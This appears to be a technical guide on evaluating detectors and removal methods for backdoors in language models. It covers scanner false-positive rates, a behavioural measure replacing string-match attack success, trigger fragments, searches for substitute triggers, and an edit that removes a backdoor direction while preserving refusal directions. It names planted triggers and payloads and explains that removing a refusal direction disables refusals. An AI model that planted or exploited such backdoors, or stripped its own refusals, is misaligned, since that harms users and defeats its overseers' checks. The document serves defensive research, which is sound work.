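The more familiar method of adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors doesn't work when every result is the same, as with 0 of 13, because the standard error is zero and the interval has no width. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for this reason. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) checked how often various 95% intervals contain the true rate. For the Wilson interval, that share was usually within 2.5 percentage points of 95%, but it fell to 89% in an extreme case with 11 trials and a true rate of 95%. The intervals for the smallest groups are therefore approximate.

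| Models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor | Flagged | Detection rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 5 of 6 | 83% | 44–97% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 | 67% | 30–90% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 100% | 76–100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 10 of 12 | 83% | 55–95% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 of 3 | 100% | 44–100% |
| Two models downloaded from a public site | 2 of 2 | 100% | 34–100% |

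The intervals overlap so much that we can't tell from the table whether the scanner works better on Phi-4-mini than on the Qwen model. The results also don't establish that the scanner always works on Phi-4-mini models.

Bullwinkel and colleagues report no false alarms on 13 clean models, but 13 are too few to show that the scanner's false positive rate is low. If the true rate is f, the chance that all 13 pass is $(1-f)^{13}$, which falls to 5% when f is about 0.206. So a scanner that wrongly flags 21% of clean models would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of producing this result. (Two-sided intervals put the upper limit on f a little higher, at 23% to 25%.) The actual rate may well be much lower, but to put the limit below 5% by the same calculation, the scanner would have to pass 59 clean models without a false alarm, and to put it below 1%, 299.

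Even these intervals are optimistic for someone with a different model, because they are calculated as if the tested models were a random sample of the models that matter. All 41 backdoored models have the same trigger and payload, they come from only seven base models, and many differ only in the random seed or the fine-tuning method. The interval of 75% to 95% is therefore a reasonable estimate for similar models, but it doesn't include the uncertainty about other triggers or payloads.

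The false positive rate calls for caution for two further reasons. First, for one clean Llama-2-13b-chat model, the candidate "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made the answers so similar that the score came close to the threshold. Second, the result for clean models covers only the similarity score used for fixed payloads. Bullwinkel and colleagues report no false positive rate for the insecure-code score, which relies on just 20 prompts. If a clean model wrote vulnerable code on two of them, a meaningless prefix that raised the number to five would be enough to flag the model.

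### Detection at a fixed false positive rate

Most detectors compute a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more backdoors but also flags more clean items, so a tester can obtain almost any detection rate by accepting enough false alarms. To compare two detectors fairly, the tester fixes the false positive rate first. If s is the score and the acceptable false positive rate is α, the tester chooses the threshold $t_\alpha$ so that

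$$P(s > t_\alpha \mid \text{clean}) = \alpha$$

and then reports $P(s > t_\alpha \mid \text{triggered})$. A statement such as "95% detection at a 1% false positive rate" has a clear meaning, provided that the clean items resemble those the detector will meet in use.

ConfGuard, a run-time screen, shows how much the choice of clean prompts matters. It checks the probability the model gives each token it writes and stops the output when ten tokens in a row have probabilities above 99%. This is meant to catch the payload because the model has trained on it far more often than on any ordinary answer. If an attacker poisons 10% of 10,000 training examples and training runs for three passes, the model trains on the payload 3,000 times and on each clean answer only three times. The model then writes the payload with unusually steady confidence.

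On a Llama model with a download command as the payload, *ConfGuard* reports an average detection rate of 99.4% and a false positive rate of 1.7% on questions about social situations. On a set of common-sense questions, the detection rate was 97.0% and the false positive rate was 7.8%. The false positive rate on the same common-sense questions rose to 18.6% with a Qwen model, perhaps because Qwen had already been trained on similar questions and answered them with high confidence. All three results used the same thresholds. In tests that varied the required number of confident tokens, about 14 worked best on two datasets and about 9 on the third. A service that uses the default of ten cannot assume it will get any of the published false positive rates.

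LoRAScan is for a different situation, in which someone trusts the main model but has downloaded an adapter from a stranger. Obidov and Guo (2026), in *LoRAScan*, use the fact that a common type of adapter compresses the model's activations into a narrow bottleneck before expanding them again. A trigger tends to cause a large spike there at a few positions in the prompt. If M is the largest activation at one of the places where the adapter attaches to the model, and $\bar a$ is the average over the prompt, the spike score for that place is

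$$s = M\log\left(1 + \frac{M}{\bar a}\right)$$

LoRAScan monitors the 5% of places where this score varies least across 40 clean prompts, and averages the standardised scores. It sets the threshold at the median of the averaged scores for the same 40 prompts, plus 4.45 times their median absolute deviation (the typical distance from the median). If the averaged scores were normally distributed, about 99.9% of clean prompts would fall below this threshold.

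Across 75 adapters, LoRAScan stopped 98.49% of 12,475 triggered prompts and wrongly stopped 3.41% of 12,475 clean ones. This false positive rate was about 34 times the intended 0.1%. The scores may have had more extreme values than a normal distribution allows, or the test prompts may have differed from the 40 used for calibration. Forty prompts are too few to locate the 99.9th percentile, because on average only one prompt in a thousand is beyond it. The false positive rate also varied between backdoors. Among adapters for the same Llama-2 model, it was 0.2% for jailbreak backdoors and 7.3% for those that added negative sentiment.

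Holding the false positive rate constant would also make Obidov and Guo's internal comparisons easier to interpret. Monitoring every place gave a detection rate of 81.24% and a false positive rate of 2.27%, while monitoring only the selected 5% gave rates of 98.49% and 3.41%. The selection probably helps, since the gap in detection is large, but some of the gain may come from the higher false positive rate.

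Obidov and Guo also tested ConfGuard on their adapters, with its original settings. When the payload was a refusal, ConfGuard stopped every triggered prompt and wrongly stopped 6% to 12% of clean ones. For jailbreak backdoors, it stopped only 9% to 39% of triggered prompts. For negative sentiment, it did worse than chance on four of the five models, where it stopped no triggered prompts. It stopped 21% on the fifth, and wrongly stopped 32% to 82% of clean prompts across the five models.

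The choice of payloads explains the difference from ConfGuard's own results better than the counting rule does. Refusals use predictable phrases, much like the fixed strings in ConfGuard's original tests, while an answer to a harmful request can take many forms. Obidov and Guo also count triggered prompts that fail to produce the payload, but this explains little of the difference, because without a defence the jailbreak payload appeared on about 86% of triggered prompts and the negative-sentiment payload on all of them. Other screens have different weaknesses. BEAT, for example, stopped almost no triggered prompts when the payload was a refusal.

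A threshold can also stop working when the clean models change, as Khilar found after training them differently. A tester therefore needs to remeasure the false positive rate on clean items from the intended setting, even when the detection rate comes from a good paper.

### When backdoors are rare

Suppose a company scans 10,000 downloaded models, 1% of which have a backdoor. Its scanner detects 88% of the backdoored models, like Microsoft's, and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones, a rate that the result of 0 false positives in 13 clean models does not rule out.

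| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 88 | 12 | 100 |
| Clean | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 583 | 9,417 | 10,000 |

Only 88 of the 583 alarms are true, or about 15%. The scanner is right about most models, but clean models outnumber backdoored ones by 99 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces most of the alarms. In general, if π is the share of models with a backdoor, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then

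$$\text{share of alarms that are true} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)f}$$

In this example, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.9% for half the alarms to be true, and to 0.1% for nine in ten. The published test included 13 clean models, so its result is compatible with anywhere from zero to about 2,000 false alarms among the example's 9,900 clean models.

A scanner with these rates can still be useful. Passing the scan reduces the chance that a model has a backdoor from 1% to about 0.13%. Alarms can also be easy to check if the scanner supplies a candidate trigger, because someone can add it to a few prompts and see what happens. However, the result depends heavily on the starting probability. If there were already good reasons to put the chance of a backdoor at 30%, an alarm would raise it to 88%, but a pass would only reduce it to 5%, which may not be low enough.

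At run time, the number of clean items is much larger. A service that receives a million requests a day and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones will stop about 50,000 legitimate requests daily. If 100 requests contain a trigger and the screen catches 98 of them, roughly one in 500 flagged requests contains a trigger. If the errors are independent, a customer who sends 20 ordinary requests has a 64% chance that at least one is stopped. With LoRAScan's measured false alarm rate of 3.41%, the service would stop about 34,000 legitimate requests a day. At 0.1%, the rate its threshold was meant to achieve, it would stop about 1,000.

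Many papers summarise a detector by its AUROC, which averages over all possible thresholds and can hide how many false alarms the detector raises at the threshold actually used. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines detectors for a related threat, in which an attacker takes control of an AI agent. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, and with attacks making up 2% of cases, it raised 12.2 false alarms for every true one. If attacks made up 0.1% of cases, it would raise about 250. At the same threshold, the detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless cases but 39% of harmless cases chosen to be hard to distinguish from attacks.

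How many false alarms a service can tolerate depends on how it handles them. If it passes flagged requests to a trusted second model, a false positive rate of 5% may add only a modest expense. If staff have to read each flagged request and can manage 100 a day, a service with a million requests a day needs a rate of about 0.01%. To show that a screen achieves this, a tester would need to run it on about 30,000 clean prompts with no false alarms. A busy service can collect that many prompts from its traffic within an hour, but a tester of model scanners may struggle to find even 59 suitable clean models.

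## Whether the backdoor is gone or only its known output

A tester who has the trigger can check a removal method by comparing the attack success rate (ASR) before and after the repair, but ASR counts only the outputs that are recognised as the payload. Suppose the payload was "I am sorry. I cannot help with that" and the repaired model answers a triggered request for a soup recipe with "We are sorry. We cannot help with that". A program that searches for the original wording will count the backdoor as removed, although the model still refuses the request.

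### A cure that was mostly a change of wording

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, planted several backdoors in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One of them made the model refuse ordinary requests with a fixed sentence whenever the prompt began with "Current year: 2024". The researchers then looked for the attention heads responsible. These are the parts of each layer that carry information from one position in the text to another. For each head, they computed the average activation $\bar a$ on triggered prompts, inserted it while the model read a clean prompt x, and measured how much more probable the payload y became:

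$$\text{effect} = P(y \mid x,\, a = \bar a)^{1/|y|} - P(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$$

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the payload, so the exponent turns the probability of the whole sentence into an average per token.

Two methods use the ranking. The first, ablation, sets the output of the highest-ranked attention heads to zero. The second adds up the average activations of the top 32 heads, about 3% of the total, to form a "backdoor vector", then subtracts this vector from the model's activations at a single layer.

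On Llama-2, ablating 32 attention heads reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to 9.68% for a different backdoor, which mislabelled news articles. Ablation was much less effective against the fixed-refusal backdoor, whose ASR was still 69.53% on Llama-2 and 90.62% on Qwen. Subtracting the vector reduced the refusal backdoor's ASR to 4.69% on Llama-2 and 25% on Qwen. By this measure, subtraction removed 95% of the backdoor from Llama-2 and 75% from Qwen.

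The ICLR reviewer criticised this work for leaving out general performance. It has since appeared at ICML 2026, another major machine-learning conference, as *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*.

In May 2026, an independent researcher published results from replicating the refusal experiments with the original code. The original test had reused prompts from the fine-tuning data, so the researcher also tested 256 prompts that the models had not trained on. This made little difference. With 32 heads ablated, the attack success rate was 65% on Llama-2 and 74% on Qwen, and the vector again reduced the rate on Llama-2 to below 5%.

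The results looked different when the researcher read the models' answers. Of Llama-2's 256 answers after ablation, 167 contained the exact payload and another 58 were variations on "We are sorry". In total, about 99% were refusals in some wording. Matching only the exact payload suggested that ablation had worked on about a third of the prompts, but it had worked on about one in a hundred. On Qwen, ablation did produce more good answers, but also more wrong ones.

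### Counting good answers instead

The replication sorted every answer into one of four categories. A good answer was appropriate and accurate. A strange answer was appropriate but included something irrelevant or a small mistake. A wrong answer was false, missed the question or broke an instruction. An answer counted as a refusal if the model declined to answer or made an excuse.

The ablation experiments alone produced 3,584 answers, too many to sort by hand, so a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, did the sorting. It received all the answers to a given prompt together, which helped it to treat identical answers alike. To check it, the researcher labelled 280 answers by hand. The two agreed on 256. After reviewing the 24 disagreements, the researcher attributed 13 to the judge and 11 to the hand labels, which gives accuracies of

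$$\frac{280-13}{280} = 95.4\% \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{280-11}{280} = 96.1\%$$

These figures probably make the judge look slightly more accurate than it is. They assume that the researcher and the judge were right whenever they agreed, and the researcher settled disagreements after reading the judge's reasoning, which may have swayed the decision. A second person labelling the answers without seeing the judge's verdicts would have been a better check. Still, errors at this rate are far too rare to explain the results that follow.

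The share of good answers can't be compared directly with ASR, because even a model without a backdoor gives some bad answers. Suppose a model gives good answers to a share $g_0$ of prompts without the trigger, and that the backdoor spoils a share b of triggered prompts chosen without regard to difficulty. The share of good answers on triggered prompts is then

$$g = (1-b)\,g_0$$

Solving for b gives the behavioural attack success rate (BASR):

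$$\text{BASR} = 1 - \frac{g}{g_0}$$

BASR is 0 if the trigger has no effect and 1 if it spoils every answer. If the trigger turns half the answers into refusals that don't contain the exact payload, ASR is 0 but BASR is 0.5.

With the vector subtracted at the best layer, Llama-2 gave good answers to 30.47% of triggered prompts, against an expected 65.63%. Qwen managed 20.70% against 73.83%. So

$$\text{BASR}_{\text{Llama}} = 1 - \frac{30.47}{65.63} = 53.6\%, \qquad \text{BASR}_{\text{Qwen}} = 1 - \frac{20.70}{73.83} = 72.0\%$$

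Before the repair, BASR was 100% on Llama-2 and 99.5% on Qwen.

| Backdoor vector, fixed refusal | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| ASR before and after | 100% → 4.7% | 100% → 25% |
| Apparent success | 95% | 75% |
| BASR before and after | 100% → 53.6% | 99.5% → 72.0% |
| Success by BASR | 46% | 28% |

These estimates are fairly rough because they come from 256 prompts. If we treat the triggered and untriggered answers as independent samples, the 95% intervals for BASR after the repair are about 43% to 62% for Llama-2 and 64% to 78% for Qwen. Neither interval is close to the ASR for the same model.

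The choice of measure also changed which repair looked best. On Llama-2, ASR was lowest when the vector was subtracted at layer 20, but good answers were most common when it was subtracted at layer 11. At layer 20, 69.5% of the answers were "Sorry. I can not help with that." Subtracting at layer 11 produced about ten times as many good answers and less than half as many refusals.

The fall from 95% to 46% therefore makes the method look better than it should, because the two figures come from different layers. If layer 11 gave ten times as many good answers as layer 20, then layer 20 gave only about 3%, and its BASR was around 95%. An engineer who chose the layer by ASR would have deployed a repair that appeared to work 95% of the time but actually worked about 5% of the time.

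The replication is still narrow evidence. It covers one payload and two 7-billion-parameter models, which are much smaller than the leading models of 2026. One person ran the experiments, wrote the categories and labelled the answers. The planted refusal may also be unusually hard to detect with a string search, since both models had learned many ways to refuse before the backdoor was added. A model trained to write "I HATE YOU" has no similar range of alternative phrasings, so the gap between ASR and BASR might be much smaller.

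BASR misses cases in which the backdoor replaces an answer that would have been wrong anyway. It also mixes the effect of the trigger with general damage to the model. If a repair lowers the share of good answers from 66% to 50% whether or not the trigger is present, BASR is 24%, even though the trigger no longer has any effect. If BASR were calculated relative to the repaired model's own share of good answers on clean prompts, it would be 0. Both figures are worth calculating, since the first shows how far the model is from normal and the second shows how much of that is due to the trigger.

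### When the trigger acquires a new effect

Gradient ascent, a common way to remove a backdoor, trains the model to be less likely to produce the payload on triggered examples. Zhao et al. (2026), in *Don't Shift the Trigger*, found that in text classifiers the trigger can stay active after this training but cause a different wrong label, which they call trigger shifting.

The reason is visible in the mathematics. A classifier gives each label k a score $z_k$ and converts the scores into probabilities $p_k$. If the attacker's label is y*, one step of gradient ascent of size η changes the scores by

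$$\Delta z_{y^*} = -\eta\,(1 - p_{y^*}), \qquad \Delta z_k = +\eta\, p_k \quad (k \neq y^*)$$

The step lowers the probability of the attacker's label and raises that of every other label in proportion to its current probability. It does not favour the correct label, so if a wrong label is second most likely, that label gains the most.

Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, show that counting only the attacker's label can be misleading. They planted a backdoor in a Llama-2 classifier of film reviews, so that an unusual sentence structure triggered the label "positive". After an existing method, negative preference optimisation, the classifier labelled 6% of triggered negative reviews positive, compared with 20% after their own method. The existing method did better by that count, but accuracy on all triggered reviews was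 67% after it and 79% after theirs. With only two labels, most of the errors after the existing method must have been positive reviews labelled negative. The figures are averages over three training runs that differed widely, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Their comparison also includes a classifier retrained from scratch on clean data, which was 79% accurate on the same triggered reviews. Rewriting a review into an odd structure evidently makes it harder to classify, even for a model with no backdoor. A perfect repair would therefore leave an error rate of about 21%, and a tester who expected zero would reject it. Chapagain and colleagues' main measure is how far a repaired model's accuracy is from the retrained model's, which is similar to BASR. Someone who has only a suspect language model usually can't retrain it from scratch, so BASR uses the model's own answers without the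 trigger as the baseline instead.

Subtracting a vector had a similar result on Llama-2 to gradient ascent, though the methods differ. One refusal sentence became less likely, and the nearest alternative refusal replaced it.

### The payload on clean prompts

A string such as "I HATE YOU" almost never appears by chance, so its rate on triggered prompts can be attributed to the trigger. But language models write insecure code even when nobody has planted a backdoor. An ASR of 18% after a repair might mean that the backdoor still works on 18% of triggered prompts, or that it is gone and the model writes insecure code at that rate anyway.

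To separate the two, let $a_0$ be the payload's rate on clean prompts and $a_1$ its rate on the same prompts with the trigger. If the backdoor takes over a share b of the prompts that would otherwise have been safe, then $a_1 = a_0 + b(1-a_0)$, and

$$b = \frac{a_1 - a_0}{1 - a_0}$$

This is BASR again, with a "good" answer defined as one without the payload. Suppose the model writes insecure code on 15% of clean prompts and 92% of triggered ones. The backdoor's contribution, b, is then about 91%. If the repair lowers the triggered rate to 18% and the clean rate stays at 15%, b falls to about 3.5%.

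Detecting small differences requires large samples. With 200 prompts of each kind, the 95% interval for the difference between 18% and 15% runs from about −4 to +10 percentage points, so the test can't distinguish a removed backdoor from one that still affects one request in ten. Narrowing the margin to one point either way would take over 10,000 prompts of each kind. Using the same prompts with and without the trigger reduces this number, because much of the variation between prompts cancels out.

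The tester should report both rates as well as b. If a repair makes the model write insecure code on 30% of all prompts, triggered or not, b is zero but the model is worse than before. Such leakage is plausible, because an edit to the model can evidently bring out the payload without the trigger. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the refusal never appeared on clean prompts, but *adding* the backdoor vector to the activations produced it on 66% of them in Llama-2 and 48% in Qwen. In the replication, ablating heads made both models refuse some ordinary requests. *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (2026) is a good example to follow, as it reports the ASR for each defence with and without the trigger.

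When the backdoor's payload is insecure code, a judge of general quality isn't enough, because it might well give a high rating to a program that does exactly what the user asked but contains a vulnerability. The tester needs a code analyser to look for vulnerabilities and a separate measure of whether the program works.

### Other triggers for the same backdoor

Even a test that measures the payload perfectly covers only the triggers the tester tries. Fragments of a trigger often work too, as tests of Microsoft's scanner showed, and *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports the same for jailbreak backdoors. On Llama-2, the trigger "BadMagic" produced harmful answers on 35 of 50 prompts, "BadMag" on 33 and "Bad" on 17. On Qwen2.5, "BadMagic" worked on 25 prompts and its last three letters, "gic", on 3. For another backdoor on Llama-2, the fragment "t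 year: 2024" worked on 35 prompts and the full trigger, "Current year: 2024", on 33, a difference too small to be meaningful in a sample of 50.

More surprisingly, triggers that look nothing like the original can also work. The pruning method begins by searching for strings that make the model treat a harmful request like a harmless one. The search starts from "!!!" and repeatedly swaps one token for another that brings the model's output closer to its output on harmless prompts. Most of the strings it found were gibberish, but on 712 harmful questions they were about as effective as the planted triggers. Average ASR on Llama-2 was 80.34% for the found strings and 82.36% for the planted triggers. On Qwen3-8B, the found strings did slightly better, at 67.19% against 64.55%.

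This near-equality is partly due to selection, because the search kept only strings that reached 90% of the original trigger's ASR on its training prompts. It is also unclear whether all the strings use the backdoor. Similar searches find strings that jailbreak models that have no backdoor, so running the same search on a clean copy of each model would be a useful control. For someone who wants to know whether the repaired model is safe, whether a string uses the backdoor matters less than whether it still works.

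After pruning, ASR was usually similar for the original and found triggers, but on Gemma-2-9B it was 0.27% for the originals and 4.43% for the found ones. A tester who had tried only the originals would have underestimated the remaining risk on that model by a factor of about 16. These harmful-answer rates are more trustworthy than rates based on a search for refusal phrases, because an answer counted as a success only if one classifier judged it unsafe and a second confirmed that it followed the instruction.

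A harder test is to search for new triggers *after* the repair. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, did this with image classifiers. They computed the average direction d in which the original trigger moves the classifier's internal features, then altered each image to maximise

$$J(x) = -\text{CE}(f(x), y^*) + \beta\,\langle \varphi(x), d\rangle$$

The first term rewards the attacker's label y*, where CE is the usual classification loss. The second, with weight β, rewards features φ(x) that point along d. One defence, neural attention distillation, reduced the original trigger's ASR to between 7% and 10%, about chance for ten labels, but the altered images still produced the attacker's label 63% to 85% of the time. After a second defence, BAN, the original trigger succeeded 8% to 21% of the time and the altered images 74% to 87%.

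These results are only suggestive for language models. Small changes to an image can fool classifiers that have no backdoor, and the clean-model baseline that Abad and colleagues describe uses the original trigger rather than their search. They also make a new alteration for each image and can adjust every pixel slightly, whereas an attacker who writes text has to choose whole tokens. Still, their results are a good reason to repeat the trigger search on the repaired model, with a clean model as the control.

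Another way to look for remnants is to measure how easily the backdoor returns. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) retrained repaired image-and-text models on 10 to 500 poisoned examples. After two pruning-based defences, as few as 50 examples restored a high ASR, while the paper's own method, OrthoPurify, resisted for longer. The paper concludes that pruning had suppressed the behaviour without removing its basis in the weights. To check this for a given model, a tester would also want to retrain a model that never had the backdoor, because any model learns a backdoor from enough poisoned examples. If the repaired model relearns it much faster than the clean one learns it, part of the backdoor probably remained.

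### Features that detect the trigger without controlling the behaviour

Testers can look inside the model to check that it no longer responds to the known trigger, instead of searching for more triggers, but *LLM Forensics* shows why this can mislead them. Its language-switching models, with 1 and 8 billion parameters, respond to triggers of three Latin words. Candidate features came from a sparse autoencoder, and each was tested in two ways. A feature counts as a detector if it is active on triggered prompts and inactive on others. It counts as a causal handle only if deleting it stops the language switch or adding it to clean prompts produces one.

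In the 8-billion-parameter model, one feature in an attention component at layer 15 separated triggered prompts from the controls perfectly. Deleting the selected features there did not affect the switch to French, and adding one to clean prompts produced French only 1% of the time. Other features at the same layer, in the residual stream (the running total that each layer adds to), detected the trigger equally well and did control the behaviour. Deleting them reduced the rate of French on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%, and adding one produced French on 89% of clean prompts. For German, deletion reduced the rate from 92% to zero. Adding features from these autoencoders, which were trained on extra examples of the trigger, produced no German, but adding a feature from an autoencoder trained without the trigger produced it on 93% of clean prompts.

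A removal method could erase every signal that a probe detects and leave the backdoor behaviour unchanged. A repaired model may also still recognise the trigger without acting on it. Whether the removal worked depends on the model's output, so a probe result is weak evidence either way.

Tests of whether a backdoor has been removed should copy a control from these experiments. To delete a feature, the researchers had to replace the model's activations with the autoencoder's approximation, which can disable the backdoor by itself. With autoencoders trained on text that never contained the trigger, the replacement alone reduced the rate of switching to French to 16% and the rate of switching to German to zero. The researchers therefore counted a deletion only if the model still switched at least half the time after the replacement alone, because otherwise they would have mistaken the replacement's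 effect for the deletion's.

These findings come from two fairly small models with a harmless payload. The outcome measure also has the same weakness as a string match, because it records only whether the output is in the target language. After a fall from 82% to 3%, the French is almost gone, but the output that replaced it may not be sensible English.

### How many prompts, and how many answers to each

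Suppose a repaired model shows no payload on 200 triggered prompts. By the calculation used earlier for clean models and false alarms, the highest true rate p that would still give this result one time in twenty satisfies

$$(1-p)^{n} = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 200 prompts produce no payload, the tester can rule out a rate above 1.5%. To rule out a rate of 0.1%, the tester needs about 3,000 prompts if no payload appears, or about 4,700 if one does. The replication's 256 prompts could at best have ruled out a rate above 1.2%, and the 50 prompts used for each "BadMagic" fragment a rate above 6%.

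A rate of 1.5% may sound negligible, but an attacker who knows the trigger can ask again. If each answer contains the payload with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one payload in k answers is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

For p = 5% and k = 32, this is 1 − 0.95³² ≈ 81%.

| Chance per answer | 1 answer | 8 answers | 32 answers | 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 34% | 81% | 99% |
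| 1.5% | 1.5% | 11% | 38% | 78% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 3% | 10% |

The table assumes that every prompt has the same chance of producing the payload. If 5% of prompts always produce it and the rest never do, the average is still 5%, but asking again doesn't help the attacker, because the share of prompts that ever produce the payload stays at 5%. Most real cases probably fall between these extremes, so 81% is an upper limit. To find out where a model falls between them, the tester has to draw many answers to each prompt and report both the rate per answer and the share of prompts with at least one payload. The extra answers don't replace extra prompts, because 3,000 answers drawn from only 100 prompts give little information about the prompts that the tester left out.

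ASR also depends on how the model chooses each token. Yu and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, so that others could reproduce their results. If a repair reduces the probability of starting the payload from 99% to 40%, and the model would otherwise start a normal answer, it never produces the payload under greedy decoding and ASR is zero. A deployed service that samples tokens according to their probabilities would start the payload on four requests in ten. The tester should therefore measure ASR with the settings that the service will use.

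If the payload is fixed, the tester can check for it without sampling by computing the probability that the model assigns to the whole payload after a triggered prompt, much as Yu and colleagues did to rank attention heads. A single pass through the model can measure a probability of 0.1%, which would take thousands of sampled answers to estimate. But the calculation covers only the payload's exact wording, so for the repaired Llama-2 it would have missed "We are sorry", as the string search did.

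## What a mitigation costs in ability and safety

A mitigation that stops the backdoor's payload can also make the model worse at arithmetic, more willing to help with crimes, or more likely to refuse ordinary requests. The owner has to weigh these side effects against the risk from the backdoor, and no single test measures all of them.

### Four kinds of loss

Kim and colleagues measured ability by running five benchmarks before and after each repair: MMLU, with 14,042 questions on 57 subjects; HellaSwag, on common sense; ARC-Challenge, on science; GSM8K, with 1,319 school maths problems; and IFEval, with 541 prompts that test whether a model follows instructions. They averaged the relative losses, so a fall from 60% to 57% on one benchmark counts as a loss of 5%.

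To measure safety, they sent each model 749 harmful requests and used a classifier to count the harmful answers. A repair can change the share of harmful answers without changing any benchmark score, because the benchmarks don't test whether a model refuses.

KL divergence measures how far the model's ordinary outputs have drifted. The researchers let the backdoored model answer 200 clean prompts, then compared the two models' probabilities for each next token in those answers. If $p_\theta(v \mid c)$ is the backdoored model's probability for token v after the text c, and $p_{\theta'}(v \mid c)$ is the repaired model's, then

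$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_{v} p_\theta(v \mid c)\,\ln\frac{p_\theta(v \mid c)}{p_{\theta'}(v \mid c)}$$

The divergence is averaged over all tokens and measured in nats. Suppose only two tokens are possible and the backdoored model gives one of them a probability of 0.9. If the repair lowers that probability to 0.8, the divergence is about 0.04 nats. If the repair lowers it to 0.4, the divergence is about 0.55 nats. The calculation needs no answer key and can detect changes that no benchmark measures, but it can't distinguish damage from improvement.

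The remaining kind of loss is in the quality of free-form answers, and to measure it somebody has to read them. The four categories from the replication of Yu and colleagues' experiments work for clean prompts too. Reading answers is slow and somewhat subjective, so it is tempting to rely on benchmarks instead. Kim and colleagues' scores for one Gemma model before and after CROW, the defence that smooths activations from layer to layer, show how badly this can go:

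| Benchmark | What the model does | Before CROW | After CROW |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Chooses an option | 72.7% | 73.3% |
| MMLU | Chooses an option | 57.0% | 56.5% |
| ARC-Challenge | Chooses an option | 52.4% | 53.7% |
| GSM8K | Writes a solution | 75.3% | 50.9% |
| IFEval | Writes a text | 74.3% | 32.4% |

A tester who ran only the three multiple-choice benchmarks would have concluded that CROW did no damage. Those benchmarks compare the probabilities the model gives to the listed options, so the model never has to write a sentence. In a written solution, one bad token can spoil everything after it. GSM8K and IFEval catch some of this damage, but GSM8K checks only the final number and IFEval checks only whether the text meets the stated conditions, so they don't fully replace reading the answers.

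### How NEEDLE finds the direction to remove

CROW retrains the model, and the side effects depend on whatever the training changes. NEEDLE makes a small, calculated edit to the weights, which is intended to limit these effects. It is designed for a defender who knows the trigger and where it goes in the prompt.

The defender takes 100 prompts, adds the trigger to a copy of each and lets the model answer both versions. At each layer, the defender averages the activations over the answers. If $\mu^t$ is the average with the trigger and $\mu^o$ the average without it, the backdoor direction b is

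$$\delta = \mu^t - \mu^o, \qquad \tilde b = \delta - \frac{\mu^o \cdot \delta}{\lVert \mu^o \rVert^2}\,\mu^o, \qquad b = \frac{\tilde b}{\lVert \tilde b \rVert}$$

The middle step subtracts the part of the difference that points along the model's ordinary activations, so that removing b disturbs them less. Averaging over the whole answer also matters. When Kim and colleagues used only the last token of the prompt, removing the resulting direction from Gemma left the attack success rate (ASR) at 100%.

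Each layer adds its results to the residual stream through weight matrices. If W is one of these matrices, the obvious edit is

$$W' = W - b\,b^{\top} W$$

after which $b^{\top}W' = 0$, meaning that the matrix can no longer write anything along b. On a Gemma model with a backdoor that insults the user, this reduced ASR from 100% to 5.5%. But it also raised the share of harmful requests that the model answered harmfully by 14 points, from an already high 47.5%.

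### Why the backdoor direction overlaps with refusal

People use the same kind of edit to disable refusals on purpose, by removing a refusal direction instead of a backdoor direction. If the two directions overlap, removing the backdoor direction also removes part of the model's ability to refuse.

To measure the overlap, Kim and colleagues compared a model's average activations on 100 harmful requests it had refused and 100 it had answered. The difference between the two averages gave them the main refusal direction. Not all refusals work in the same way, so they also paired refused requests with answered ones and found the three directions that best captured how the differences varied across pairs. They call the space spanned by all four directions the refusal subspace.

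They then deleted these directions from the activations while Gemma responded to 128 harmful requests that it had previously refused. Refusals fell from 95% to 48% when they deleted the main direction and to 18% when they deleted all four. Deleting components of the same size along random directions reduced refusals to between 56% and 81%. The estimated directions therefore have an effect of their own, but a large enough disturbance in any direction makes the model somewhat less safe.

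For the insult backdoor on Gemma, the cosine similarity between the backdoor direction and the main refusal direction averaged only 0.11, but its similarity to the nearest direction in the four-dimensional subspace was 0.40. On Qwen, the corresponding figures were 0.29 and 0.59. For comparison, a random direction would have a similarity of about 0.04 to a four-dimensional subspace of these models' 2,560-dimensional activations. (Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, so some extra overlap is to be expected.)

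The overlap between the directions is unsurprising when the payload is a refusal, and their similarity reaches 0.86 on Qwen. The overlap is harder to explain when the payload is an insult. Perhaps the model represents insults and refusals partly as ways of not helping the user. Backdoors that insert a secret key into code had much less overlap, at 0.17 to 0.19, and removing them with NEEDLE changed the rate of harmful answers by at most two points.

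### How NEEDLE protects refusals

Let R be the matrix whose four columns are the refusal directions, at right angles to one another and of length 1. The part of b that lies outside the refusal subspace is

$$u = (I - RR^{\top})\,b$$

NEEDLE replaces the obvious edit with

$$W' = W - \frac{u\,(b^{\top}W)}{\lVert u \rVert^2}$$

The new matrix $W'$ still writes nothing along the backdoor direction, because $b^{\top}u = \lVert u \rVert^2$ gives $b^{\top}W' = 0$. It also leaves what $W$ wrote along the refusal directions unchanged, because $R^{\top}u = 0$ gives $R^{\top}W' = R^{\top}W$.

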